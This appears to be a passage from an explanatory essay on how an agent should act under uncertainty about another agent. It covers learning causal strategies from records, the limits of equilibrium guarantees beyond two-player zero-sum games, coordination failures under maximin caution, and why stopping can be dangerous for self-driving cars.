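In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues found that agents could learn strategies for experimenting from examples of others doing it. The agents could then use those strategies in new situations, especially if their training included explanations. The paper adds that learning by acting can still be much more effective. A system trained only on records can therefore learn how to investigate a target, but it still needs the opportunity to do so.

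### Where there is no safe default

The guarantees in the poker work apply only to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, an equilibrium policy secures a fixed average result against any opponent. Jeary and Turrini note that with more players, the question of which policy should count as optimal remains open, even in very small games. Pluribus won at a six-player table without such a guarantee, so a policy can work well without one.

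The problem is worse when the players have interests in common. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Both arrangements are equilibria, but the drivers will crash if they follow different ones. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) argues that an equilibrium policy can do very badly if the other players make mistakes or follow a different equilibrium, and that maximin avoids this only by being extremely conservative. As a compromise, it assumes that each of the other players is rational with a certain probability and otherwise might do anything. The observer still has to guess which equilibrium the rational players would follow.

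Caution can also bring about the result it was meant to guard against. Suppose two agents can each work alone for a payoff of 2, or join a shared project that gives each of them 4 if both join and nothing to one who joins alone. Under maximin, the observer works alone. If the target joins, the observer gets 2 instead of 4, and the target gets nothing instead of 4. The target then has good reason to work alone next time, which will make the observer's pessimism look justified. The observer could do better by starting with a small project, where it loses little if the target doesn't join, and moving to larger ones if the target cooperates.

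Doing nothing can be dangerous on the road. A car that stops on a freeway because it cannot predict the traffic may be hit from behind. If the Waymo cars that drove past school buses had really been blocking a priority vehicle, such as an ambulance, staying put could have delayed it. When every option is dangerous under some interpretation of the target's behaviour, the observer has to judge how likely each interpretation is.
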